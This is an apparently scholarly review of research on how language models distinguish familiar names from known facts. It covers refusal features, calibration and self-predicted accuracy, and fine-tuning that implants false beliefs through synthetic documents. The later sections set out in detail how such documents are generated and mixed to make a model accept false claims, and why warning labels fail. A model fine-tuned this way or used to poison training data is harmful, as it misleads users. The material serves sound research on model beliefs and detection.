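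Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. Their experiment concerns lying rather than familiarity, but the detectors' failure matters for any study that uses a probe to look for beliefs implanted through training. A change in the probe's reading could mean that the model now represents a statement as true, or that training has moved the model's activations outside the range in which the probe works. To distinguish the two, researchers need to test the probe on unrelated true and false statements after the training. If the probe no longer separates those, researchers can't trust its reading of the implanted statement.

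## Recognising a name and being confident

The truth probes in the last section read a model's activations for a whole statement. Other activations respond to a single name, and differ depending on whether the model can recall facts about it. Training data can contain a person's name much more often than a particular fact about them. Adam Tauman Kalai's name is on many research papers, for example, but his birthday may appear on one web page or none, so a model can learn to recognise his name without learning the date. If recognising a name is enough to make a model answer, it will answer such questions wrongly, as DeepSeek-V3 did three times when asked for Kalai's birthday.

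### From a familiar name to a wrong answer

The most detailed account of how this could happen comes from researchers who traced how features influence one another inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. A feature here is a pattern in the model's activations that tends to occur with one kind of content, such as the names of athletes. In this account, the features that retrieve a fact are partly separate from those that determine whether the model declines to answer.

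The assistant declines to answer by default. Features that lead to an apology and a refusal are active whenever a user asks it something, and features for unfamiliar names are active whenever a name appears. If a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, these features stay active because the model has learned nothing about him, and it declines. If the user asks about Michael Jordan, his name activates features for people the model has information about, which suppress the features for declining, and the model answers "Basketball". The default seems to come from the later training as an assistant. When the researchers gave the model the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to complete, it continued with "Pickleball".

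The model can make errors because the features for known names may respond to a name even when the model lacks the fact requested. When someone asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a plausible answer from his field, a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name activated several of the known-name features more weakly than Jordan's did, but apparently enough to stop the model from declining. It declined the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

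The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. Strengthening the known-name features made the model name a seemingly random sport for Batkin, and weakening them for Karpathy eventually made it decline to answer. However, strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make it decline to answer about Jordan, and the changes had to be large compared with the features' normal values. These are also single examples, so they show that a recognized name can lead to a wrong answer in this way, but not how many wrong answers it causes.

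### Turning the features up and down

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found similar features in Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features chosen from many thousands. They looked for features active on the last token of either known or unknown names, across basketball players, films, cities and songs. One feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

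Ferrando and colleagues called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the rest. The features therefore track what the model can recall, which exposure affects but doesn't fully determine. A name that appeared often in training still counts as unknown if the model gets every fact about it wrong. Such names are the most interesting case for the question of familiarity, but the labels don't separate them from names the model has rarely or never seen. Ferrando and colleagues later tested 283 songs released after the model's training data ended. The features for unknown names were active more often on these songs, which is better evidence of a link with exposure.

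To test whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers asked the 2-billion-parameter chat model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost all of them. It also made the model decline to say where LeBron James was born. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals for three of the four kinds of name. For example, the model normally declined to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but with the feature strengthened it said he was born on August 1, 1994. The sparse autoencoder was trained on the base model, so chat training probably used a distinction the model had already learned.

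These changes were about twice the overall size of the activations they were added to, so they might have made the model decline through a mechanism it never normally uses. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this in the same Gemma chat model. They reproduced the strong effect, raising refusals on 400 questions about unknown names from 33% to 79%. But when they set the feature to a high value within its natural range, refusals on another 400 questions rose by only 1.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 4.2).

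Their test of the known-name feature is even more relevant, because it varies how familiar a name is while keeping the fact the same. They asked 500 questions twice, once with a common name, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free*, and once with a rare one, such as "BFP4F". The common names raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying all the activations at the name from the common version into the rare one raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the known-name feature lowered it by 0.2 points. So the activations at the name carry the information needed for most of the gain, but this feature alone does not. The gain may also be due less to familiarity itself than to the model failing to identify what "BFP4F" refers to.

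Che and Li also tested a broader signal, the difference between the average activations for known and unknown names. They paired questions about known names with questions about unknown names and swapped the value of this signal within each pair. The table converts their results into percentage points.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| How much more often the model declined for unknown names | 45 | 28 |
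| Increase in declining when known names got the "unknown" value | 40 | 7 |
| Decrease in declining when unknown names got the "known" value | 3 | 17 |

If a model declines by default and recognizing a name lets it answer, the last row should show a large effect. It does in Gemma, where the "known" value removed most of the difference. In Llama, the "unknown" value was nearly enough to make the model decline, but the "known" value hardly ever made it answer. This may be because Llama carries the same information in several places, so changing one leaves the others to keep the model from answering. The exchange affected only one token at one layer, so it may understate the role of familiarity in both models.

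Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a similar gap between detecting an invented name and acting on it. From the fifth layer on, a probe on the Gemma chat model perfectly separated real and invented names. But strengthening a single feature that responded to unrecognized names, by up to 50 times, did not make the model decline to answer more often. Pushing the activations along the average difference between the two kinds of name made it invent more answers. A signal built from words that often begin cautious replies worked better, reducing invented answers from about 70% to 40%.

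Some of that perfect detection may come from spelling. Most of the invented names resembled "Norlandia", and the size of the token's input, before the model had computed anything, was enough to classify 83% of names correctly. But the model also separated common real names from obscure ones almost perfectly, which is harder to explain by odd spelling.

These tests suggest that models carry information about whether they know a name and that this information affects whether they decline to answer. The evidence that a single switch controls this behaviour is much weaker. The models tested date from 2024, and newer ones could have learned to decline differently.

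### Recognizing a name and answering anyway

Some models recognize that a name is unfamiliar but almost never decline to answer. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four sizes of Bielik, a Polish family of models. The questions asked who or what something was, in one sentence, and covered four categories: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones, such as "Roman Lewandowicz".

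Before the model wrote anything, measures of how its activity was spread over its internal units separated famous from invented names with an AUC between 0.95 and 1.00. They separated famous athletes from obscure real ones just as well, so the result does not depend only on made-up spellings. Even the smallest model recognized the famous names almost perfectly, but its answers about them were poor.

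| Parameters | Famous athletes with five correct answers out of five, strict grading | The same, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

Many wrong answers identified the subject correctly but added a false detail, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Some answers failed the strict grading because they were cut off after 64 tokens, which is one reason to look at the lenient column too. Under either grading, recognition was already near its maximum in a model that got few of the facts right.

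The models gave 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented ones. They declined twice and hedged once. Because these models had almost no default of declining to answer, recognizing a name can't explain most of these wrong answers by suppressing that default.

Models differ widely in how readily they decline to answer. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which tests whether models recognize people, found that one group often declined when it didn't recognize a name, while another always wrote a confident-looking biography. Among newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 always declined when shubhamg asked directly about the *Seinfeld* episode, while Sonnet 4.6 always answered wrongly. Both were presumably trained on a great deal of text about *Seinfeld*, so familiarity with the show doesn't by itself determine whether a model answers.

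*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that models trained on data with stronger spurious correlations were less likely to decline to answer questions about unknown people. A misleading pattern in the training data can apparently make a model less likely to decline, just as a familiar name can.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), a follow-up on Bielik, warns that making a model decline to answer whenever a name seems unfamiliar would withhold more answers about little-known subjects. This rule also would not stop the model from answering questions about Karpathy's paper or Lewandowski's championship, since those names are familiar.

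### What calibration measures

A model either answers a question or declines to, but it can be more or less confident in the answers it gives. Researchers measure this confidence by asking the model to state it as a number, by reading the probability the model assigns to its answer, or by checking whether it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

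Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 50 with 90% confidence and 50 with 60%. If it gets 45 of the first 50 and 30 of the others right, it is perfectly calibrated. If it gets only 35 of the first 50 right and still gets 30 of the others, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points on the first group and calibrated on the second. The average gap, called the expected calibration error, is then 10 points.

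A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In the calibrated case, the model got 75 of the 100 questions right. If it had given 75% confidence to every answer, it would still have been calibrated, but a user couldn't have used its confidence to decide which answers to trust.

Calibration can also hide an effect of familiarity. Here are another 100 made-up answers, all given with 80% confidence.

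| | Answers | Confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar subjects | 50 | 80% | 35 (70%) |
| Unfamiliar subjects | 50 | 80% | 45 (90%) |
| All | 100 | 80% | 80 (80%) |

The model looks perfectly calibrated overall, but it is overconfident on familiar subjects and underconfident on unfamiliar ones. Only separate results for the two groups would reveal this.

According to Brzezinka, Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that language models can largely predict whether they know the answer to a question. This left open how well models express that self-knowledge. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes current models as often overconfident when they state a number, and notes that reinforcement learning can make their calibration worse.

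### Training models to predict their own accuracy

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated what a model learns when it is trained to estimate its own accuracy. They used ten small open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. For each question, they recorded the probability that the original model assigned to the correct option. They then trained a copy of the model to predict that probability before answering.

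Before this training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04 on average). Afterwards, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the later one comes from a probe on the model's activations rather than a number the model wrote. Still, the probe's readings from the trained copies clearly predicted accuracy much better than the original models' stated confidence did.

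Yax and colleagues then asked whether the predictions tracked accuracy itself or only the consistency of the model's answers. They define consistency as

1 − H / log M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. It is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it gives one option all of it.

Suppose a question has four options, and the model gives 97% to one and 1% to each of the others. H is then 0.168, log 4 is 1.386, and consistency is 0.88. If the 97% is on the correct option, the model's accuracy by this measure is 0.97. If it is on a wrong option, accuracy is 0.01, but consistency is still 0.88, because the formula doesn't depend on which option is correct.

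On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, confidence tracked accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B, confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medicine, where the test topics differed more from the training topics, the correlation was higher with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Models trained on arithmetic also switched to tracking consistency when Yax and colleagues tested them on science or medicine. The training questions here are those used to teach the models confidence. Similarity to them does not show how often a fact occurred in the much larger collection of text from which the models first learned language.

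This explains why a confident error can go unnoticed. Consistency is a useful guide on most questions, because a competent model that strongly favours one answer is usually right, but it fails when the favoured answer is wrong. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for guessing, though its actual accuracy on many of them was close to zero. Asking the model again in such cases would most likely produce the same wrong answer.

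The arithmetic results suggest that a model can learn that it tends to be wrong on a certain kind of question, but this knowledge didn't carry over to other subjects. Yax and colleagues found that the models learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy only later. They attribute this to the fact that a model can learn about its consistency from any question, but needs feedback about the correct answers to learn about its accuracy.

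Falsehoods repeated often in training data are a likely source of consistent errors. In the earlier example of the politician, a model that gives Lyon 90% is just as consistent if he was born in Marseille, and its probabilities wouldn't reveal the error. But Yax and colleagues don't measure how often the facts occurred in the models' original training data, so their experiment doesn't show that exposure caused the consistent errors they observed. It also covers only small models that had to answer without reasoning first.

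### Familiar and unfamiliar questions of equal accuracy

A model should be more confident about familiar facts if it gets them right more often. To test whether familiarity inflates confidence beyond this, researchers need familiar and unfamiliar questions that the model answers equally accurately. If it answers 60% of each group correctly but is 85% confident on the familiar questions and 65% on the unfamiliar ones, familiarity has raised its confidence more than its accuracy justifies. Neither Brzezinka nor Yax and colleagues make this comparison, and two studies of popularity and confidence only approximate it.

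In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured an answer's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page about it. They also counted how many Wikipedia articles mentioned both the answer and the subject of the question. They measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens.

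Among wrong answers, Ni and colleagues found that models were generally more confident in an answer that often appeared together with the subject. After they controlled for the other measures of popularity, the correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.50 for films and from 0.14 to 0.66 for songs. There was no such pattern for basketball players. The subject's own popularity correlated only weakly with confidence, at −0.01 to 0.11 for films and songs and about 0.16 for basketball players. So recognizing the name in the question seems to have added little to a model's confidence once it had produced an answer. Recognition might still affect whether a model answers at all, which Ni and colleagues did not test.

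Comparing only wrong answers doesn't control for how accurate each kind of answer usually is, so a perfectly calibrated model could give the same result. Suppose that answers closely linked to the subject are right 80% of the time and loosely linked ones 30% of the time, and that the model has 80% and 30% confidence in them. Among the wrong answers, the closely linked ones still have 80% confidence and the others 30%. The correlation is then strong even though the model's confidence matches its accuracy in both groups.

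The models in the study were far from calibrated, with an average confidence of 0.765 in their wrong answers. But this doesn't show that popularity caused their overconfidence. The confidence measure also shares a weakness with Dies and colleagues' familiarity score, because the easily predicted later tokens of a famous name can raise the average across tokens even if the model was very unsure which name to give. The probability of the first token that distinguishes one name from another would be a better measure.

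Abdallah, Ali and colleagues varied the popularity of wrong answers while keeping the question the same. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that the average confidence of 22 open models stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 whether the chosen option was obscure or famous, while accuracy fell from 45% for obscure choices to 3% for famous ones. Much of that fall comes from the test's design, so it isn't clear evidence of extreme overconfidence about familiar names. Most correct answers were obscure, and in several versions of the test the researchers chose wrong options that were more popular than the correct one, so a model that picked a famous option was almost certain to be wrong. Confidence hardly rose with popularity, so the result doesn't show that a famous name makes a model more confident.

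A fairer test is to make the wrong options more famous and see whether accuracy on the same questions changes. The table shows some results, in percent, for questions from the MuSiQue dataset.

| Model | Random wrong options | Wrong options all more popular than the answer | Wrong options all less popular than the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0 | 42.0 | 41.8 |
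| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3 | 33.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1 | 58.7 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 55.4 | 64.6 |

The small models did no worse with famous wrong options. The much more capable Claude and Gemini scored 6 to 7 points lower with famous wrong options than with random ones, and about 9 points lower than with less popular ones. This is reasonable evidence that a famous name can lead these models to miss a correct answer. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that famous but irrelevant options are sometimes easier to rule out. That could explain why the small models were unaffected, though one would expect stronger models to rule them out at least as well. The researchers don't report the closed models' confidence, so we don't know whether those models were also more certain of the famous wrong answers.

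Brzezinka's smallest model allows a rough comparison at nearly equal accuracy. Under strict grading, it gave no fully correct answers about any of the 42 famous athletes, and it had presumably learned almost nothing about the obscure ones. Yet its five answers about a famous athlete agreed with one another more than its answers about an obscure one did (average entropy 0.91 against 1.49, where lower means more agreement). Familiarity may therefore have made the model more consistent without making it reliable. But many answers about famous athletes were partly right, such as those that named the correct sport but added a false title, and the correct part could explain the agreement. Grading each claim separately would help to test this by showing whether the model repeats false titles more consistently for famous athletes than for obscure ones.

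## Training a model on chosen statements

A model may be more certain of a famous wrong answer because the name appeared often in its training data, because it learned the surrounding facts well, or because the test happened to pair famous names with wrong answers. Studies of finished models can't fully separate these explanations, since the researchers didn't control what was in the training data. Researchers can control exposure by giving a model extra training, called fine-tuning, on statements they choose. They set how often each statement appears and whether it is true. If the fine-tuned copy then accepts a claim that the original model rejects, the extra training caused the difference.

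The statements must be ones the model has not already learned. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes one way to write them. A language model uses a Wikipedia passage as a template and replaces its people, countries and laws with new ones, keeping the result plausible.

Even when statements use new names, a model can sometimes guess the answers to questions about them before training. In the experiments of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, larger models scored above chance on multiple-choice questions about made-up events before they had read anything about those events. Training on documents about the events then raised the scores, while training on ordinary web text did not. Without the web-text comparison, some of the guessing could have been mistaken for learning.

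### Facts that are new to the model

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on question-answer pairs and varied how many pairs contained facts the model had not already learned. The models learned these pairs significantly more slowly than pairs consistent with their earlier training. As the models eventually learned the new facts, their tendency to make up wrong answers rose linearly.

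This could mean that new facts damage old ones, but Kang and colleagues (2024) offer another explanation in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They found that a fine-tuned model's made-up answers resemble the answers given in its unfamiliar training examples. A model trained to give definite dates for unfamiliar people will do the same for other unfamiliar people. If the trainers use "I don't know" as the answer in those examples instead, the model can learn to give that response. On this account, fine-tuning changes how readily a model answers when it has nothing to recall, and may leave its knowledge intact.

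Both findings concern facts that are new to the model, which need not be false. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) notes that such studies mostly trained models on a mixture of kinds of knowledge and tested them on short factual questions. Its experiments cover more tasks and separate the kinds of knowledge, because an average over a mixture can hide which kind causes the harm.

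### How a surprising statement spreads

Learning an unfamiliar statement can also change a model's answers about other things. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on one odd text at a time. One text described hurricanes as popular gathering places and linked joy with the colour vermilion. A model trained on it also described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion.

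They wrote 1,320 texts with the help of a language model, 110 for each of 12 keywords such as "vermilion", "Guatemala" and "electrician". The texts ranged from plain truths to shuffled words. In each experiment, a single text took one of the eight places in a training batch for 20 to 40 batches in a row, while the rest of the training went on as usual. Sun and colleagues then measured how much more probable the keyword had become after prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is":

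priming = average of p(keyword after training) / p(keyword before training)

A high score doesn't necessarily mean that the model usually gets the colour of sand wrong. If the probability of "vermilion" after the sand prompt rose from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio would be 100, but the model would still give that answer only about once in a hundred tries.

Of eight measurements taken before training, the best predictor of this spread was the keyword's probability in the new text, as computed by the model. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand spread to other prompts, while more probable ones hardly did. The pattern appeared in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and was visible after three presentations of a text, even when they were 20 batches apart. All 110 texts for a keyword share the same test prompts and starting probabilities, so differences among those texts can't come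 from some keywords being rarer to begin with.

Sun and colleagues also reduced the surprise directly by adding intermediate explanations to the 48 texts that spread most, which made the keyword easier to predict. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Llama and Gemma, and PaLM 2 still learned the original text. The additions also made the texts longer, but plain rewording reduced the spread less. This is fairly good evidence that surprise causes the spread. Sun and colleagues don't know the mechanism. In PaLM 2, a text spread more as the model memorized it better, but spread and memorization were not linked in Llama or Gemma.

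The model calls polluted water vermilion because it has become more likely to produce that word whenever the subject is colour, not because it has drawn a conclusion from the claim about joy. Its answer therefore doesn't show that it believes the new statement. In tests of truth that rely on probability, recent training on one strange text could raise the score of many statements merely because they contain its keyword. When the researchers put the text in the prompt instead of training on it, surprise predicted the spread much less well.

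### Implanting a false belief

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training can make a model accept a claim it has good reason to reject. It used 24 false claims of four kinds.

| Kind of claim | Example | What the model had already learned |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its bid to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
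| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV league in 2022 | Reports of what happened |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Specialist knowledge |
| Falsehood about basic facts | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Textbook science, repeated everywhere |

Their method, synthetic document fine-tuning, starts with several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with supporting details. A language model lists kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It then generates ideas for specific documents of each kind, writes them and revises them once. The researchers mix about 40,000 of these documents with the same number of ordinary web pages and train the model to predict the text, as in its original training. In most of the experiments, they trained Llama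 3.3 70B on one claim at a time.

They compared this with two alternatives. One was to state the claim in the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts. The other was to change the model's parameters directly to link "cake" with a baking temperature of 450°F instead of 350°F, without training the model on any documents about it.

A model that had only memorized a sentence might repeat it when asked but ignore it elsewhere, so Slocum and colleagues tested whether models also used the claims indirectly. For the cake claim, they asked models to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. To challenge the belief, they told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked what it really believed. They also had it look for errors in a text that contained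 the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

Direct editing did poorly throughout. Models given the claim in the prompt used it in related tasks but often gave it up under pressure. Models trained on documents used it in related tasks and mostly kept defending it, except for some falsehoods about basic facts. More reasoning didn't change this. When the researchers varied the length of Qwen3-32B's reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens, at most about 10% of answers switched between the true and false claims. The reasoning sometimes included the fact that most recipes use 350°F, but the model still settled on 450°F.

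These rates exclude ambiguous answers, so they cover only cases where a model clearly took one side. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a trained model might be playing a role, or might hold the belief in one setting but not another. It reports similar trouble implanting implausible claims and recommends checking each claim separately.

### What probes read after the training

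A truth probe fitted to general knowledge classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. The exceptions were again the most blatant falsehoods. However, the probe gave similar readings for claims that appeared only in the prompt, and models often abandoned those under pressure. A reading of "true" therefore does not reliably predict whether a model will keep a belief.

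Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in one smaller Llama model and added 20 topics that the training had not covered. They fitted a probe to 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all the claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

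Part of the probe responded to hypothetical scenarios, and part to how normal or statistically typical a text was. The synthetic documents contain far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have identified some falsehoods by their unusual style. If so, it again confused familiarity with truth, even though the test was designed to rule out such shortcuts.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, measured this differently. Their tool translates the activations in a model's middle layers into the words they point towards, and they counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" among the top ten. The original Qwen3-8B model scored 0.534 just after reading a false claim, compared with 0.007 for a true one. Models trained on documents about a false claim scored 0.006 for that claim and 0.324 for false claims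 that other copies had been trained on. The training removed the signal for the implanted claim and, if the two sets of claims are comparable, also seems to have weakened it for other falsehoods.

### Why plausible falsehoods hold better

Before training the model, Slocum and colleagues gave it multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false answer. By most of their measures, that probability accounted for close to 60% of the variation between claims in how well the training worked. The model's rating of how plausible a claim sounded predicted this much less well.

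A likely reason is that some false claims contradict more facts than others. If Dustin Johnson turned down a golf league, some sports reports are wrong but little else changes. An inverse cube law of gravity conflicts with the orbits of planets, the tides and every physics textbook, so a model can infer the right answer from many other facts in its training. Training a model on that claim added a belief without removing the one it contradicted. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified the same law as an error when asked to criticize a text.

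Success with events after the training data ended is less impressive than it looks. The false claims were that surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, had not happened. The original model often agreed with these claims before any training, because nothing in its data suggested otherwise. When asked open-ended questions, it also declined to answer about half the time, and the published rates exclude those cases.

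Models usually began to accept the claims after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, though the most blatant falsehoods needed more. Repeating a smaller set of documents worked nearly as well as using many different ones for plausible claims, but not for implausible ones. For one blatant falsehood about programming, acceptance fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers replaced 40,000 different documents with 2,000 repeated ones and kept the amount of training the same.

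Models used a claim more widely when the training documents were more varied. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, models did about as well on direct questions whether the documents were paraphrases of one description or came from many different prompts, but varied documents led to much better performance on the indirect tests. Familiarity with one account of a claim can therefore be enough for a model to repeat it, but the model needs to see the claim in many settings to use it in a task such as a bakery budget.

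Slocum and colleagues also varied the source to which claims were attributed. Results were about the same whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none. Removing technical language weakened some beliefs, but the rewritten documents were also more generic. Consistency and direct statements of the claim mattered much more than realism. Earlier research had suggested that models learn more from sources that look reliable. This experiment did not show that effect, but its documents all agreed, so no reliable source contradicted an unreliable one.

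### What else changes

A model trained on falsehoods may also become more credulous in general. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about a different false claim. They then asked the models whether people, places and companies unrelated to the implanted claims were real or fictional, and recorded the probability of "real" relative to "fictional".

| Probability of "real" | Original model | Average of the trained copies |
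|---|---|---|
| Real things, such as the mineral olivine | 0.946 | 0.963 |
| Invented things, such as "orrenite" | 0.008 | 0.343 |
| Famous fiction, such as Hogwarts | 0.002 | 0.063 |

The copies became much more likely to call unfamiliar names real, but they still recognized most famous fiction. A model has probably learned that Hogwarts and Bikini Bottom are fictional. It has no such information about orrenite, so a small change in what it assumes about unfamiliar names can have a large effect on its answer. Here, familiarity with a fictional name helps the model keep judging correctly that it is not real.

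The synthetic documents probably contributed, because they present invented researchers and institutes as real. But the comparison doesn't show that falsehood was the cause, since documents about a true but obscure claim might have had the same effect if they were also full of unfamiliar names. The result also comes from one small model and 24 names of each kind.

Beliefs closer to the implanted claim may change for a better reason, since someone who learns of a new planet should also expect new astronomy textbooks. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* uses probes to look for such changes, and reports that unrelated control beliefs stayed largely stable in Llama-3 8B. This fits *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, in which models trained on liberal or conservative conversations changed less on questions further from the training topics. An experimenter who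 tests only closely related beliefs and unrelated trivia could easily miss the change in how a model treats strange names.

A model can act on a claim that was not in its training data. Sutradhar and Roger trained models on documents about many false claims, putting each claim in a special tag before its document. They then put a new claim in the tag and counted how often the model acted on it without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, this rose from 9% in the original Qwen3-8B to 86% after training on 10,000 claims. In a model with 27 billion parameters, it stayed at or below 20% because the model usually identified the claim's source. The small model had learned a general habit of treating tagged text as its own knowledge, and its answers looked much like those of a model trained on thousands of documents about the claim.

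### Text that says it is false

The claim that the moon landing was faked appears in many texts that reject it. If exposure alone produces belief, a model trained on texts that reject a claim should still come to accept it. Slocum and colleagues tested this by adding a warning to the top of every synthetic document. In the short version, they wrote that the document was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. In a longer version, they also summarized the false account and pointed out which parts were wrong.

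Both warnings weakened belief in the falsehoods about basic facts, but had little or no effect on most claims, which were more plausible. A sillier label, which presented the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan", worked no better. When shown a labelled document and asked whether it was trustworthy, the original model readily said that it was not, but training on the document still implanted the claim.

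Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, found the same thing with fiction. Annotations before and after each document stated that its content was fictional, but the trained models called the claims fictional only about 9% of the time, an effect Penman calls negation neglect. In people, such a warning at first exposure tended to reverse the illusory truth effect.

The training objective suggests an explanation. A twenty-word warning is the same in every document, so the model soon predicts it perfectly and has nothing more to learn from it. The remaining hundreds of words assert the claim, and each of them changes the parameters. The warning also doesn't help the model predict those words. If every document about cakes says 450°F, the topic is enough to predict the temperature. The warning would help if the training data also included documents about cakes that said 350°F and had no warning,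 because then only the warning's presence or absence would indicate which temperature came next. Neither experiment tested such a mixture, which is closer to the text on the web.

One kind of label did prevent the false beliefs. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations whose instructions called the account false and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the instructions, the model no longer accepted any of the claims. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The model may also have had little to learn, because the instructions contained the whole false account and it could copy from them. That can't be the full explanation, since the longer warning also summarized the account and the model still came to believe it. An instruction to pretend was less effective at the top of a document, where it weakened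 the beliefs but did not prevent all of them.

Penman's solution changes how the model learns from the text, not the text itself. A separate trained module edits the parameter updates during fine-tuning so that the model learns the documents' content as fiction. With this module and no labels in the text, models called the claims fictional about 91% of the time and did at least as well as before on two general tests. The fictional marking also survived further training that pushed the model back towards the claim. A model can evidently store a claim together with the information that it is fictional, but ordinary fine-tuning on labelled documents doesn't lead it to do so.

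Slocum and colleagues also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article explaining synthetic document fine-tuning before implanting false beliefs, and it adopted them as before. The original Llama model had rated many of the synthetic documents as obviously machine-written. After training, the models rated documents on their own implanted claim as more realistic, in some cases more realistic than actual web pages.

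These experiments are the closest tests so far of whether mere exposure to a claim produces belief, and they found that for plausible claims it largely does. Apart from the label, though, each document asserted the claim confidently and with supporting detail. A page debunking the claim that the moon landing was faked argues against it throughout, and the model learns to predict those arguments too. The experiments therefore show that a model can ignore a warning attached to a persuasive text, but not that it would come to believe a claim from reading refutations of it.

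### How this differs from ordinary pretraining

Fine-tuning concentrates a lot of text on one claim. The 40,000 documents total about 20 million tokens and make up half of the training documents. They would make up only one in 1.8 million of Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens. Fine-tuning can also use less text. *From Style to Facts* (2025), which covers nearly 700 fine-tuned Gemini models, uses about 10,000 characters for each fact, or perhaps 2,500 tokens. But those facts were chosen to avoid conflict with what the model had already learned, so the training had less to override.

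The concentrated training also makes the claim unusually prominent in the model. After the simplest version of the training, one model brought up the drug Relyvrio, the subject of its implanted claim, when a user asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson. Slocum and colleagues also told models that they had recently learned something false and asked them to guess what it was. The models sometimes named the implanted claim, but they did so about as often when told that the new information was true. Their guesses reflected how prominent the subject had become and gave no sign that the models had identified the claim as true or false.

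Adding ordinary web pages to the training data reduced this prominence, as did starting each synthetic document with a short marker that the model didn't have to predict. With the marker, the model learned to bring up the subject mainly after seeing it. The model still held the belief in both cases, so how readily a model brings up a claim can change separately from whether it accepts the claim. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) likewise reports that using fewer documents or adding more unrelated text weakened the traces that fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations. However, using fewer documents also weakens the belief.

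Another difference is that the synthetic documents come last, after the model has finished its original training and learned to act as an assistant, and no later text corrects them. Web text mixes true and false accounts of the same event throughout training, along with jokes, arguments and retractions. Slocum and colleagues found that agreement among the documents was one of the main conditions for success, and web documents about a popular falsehood rarely agree in this way.

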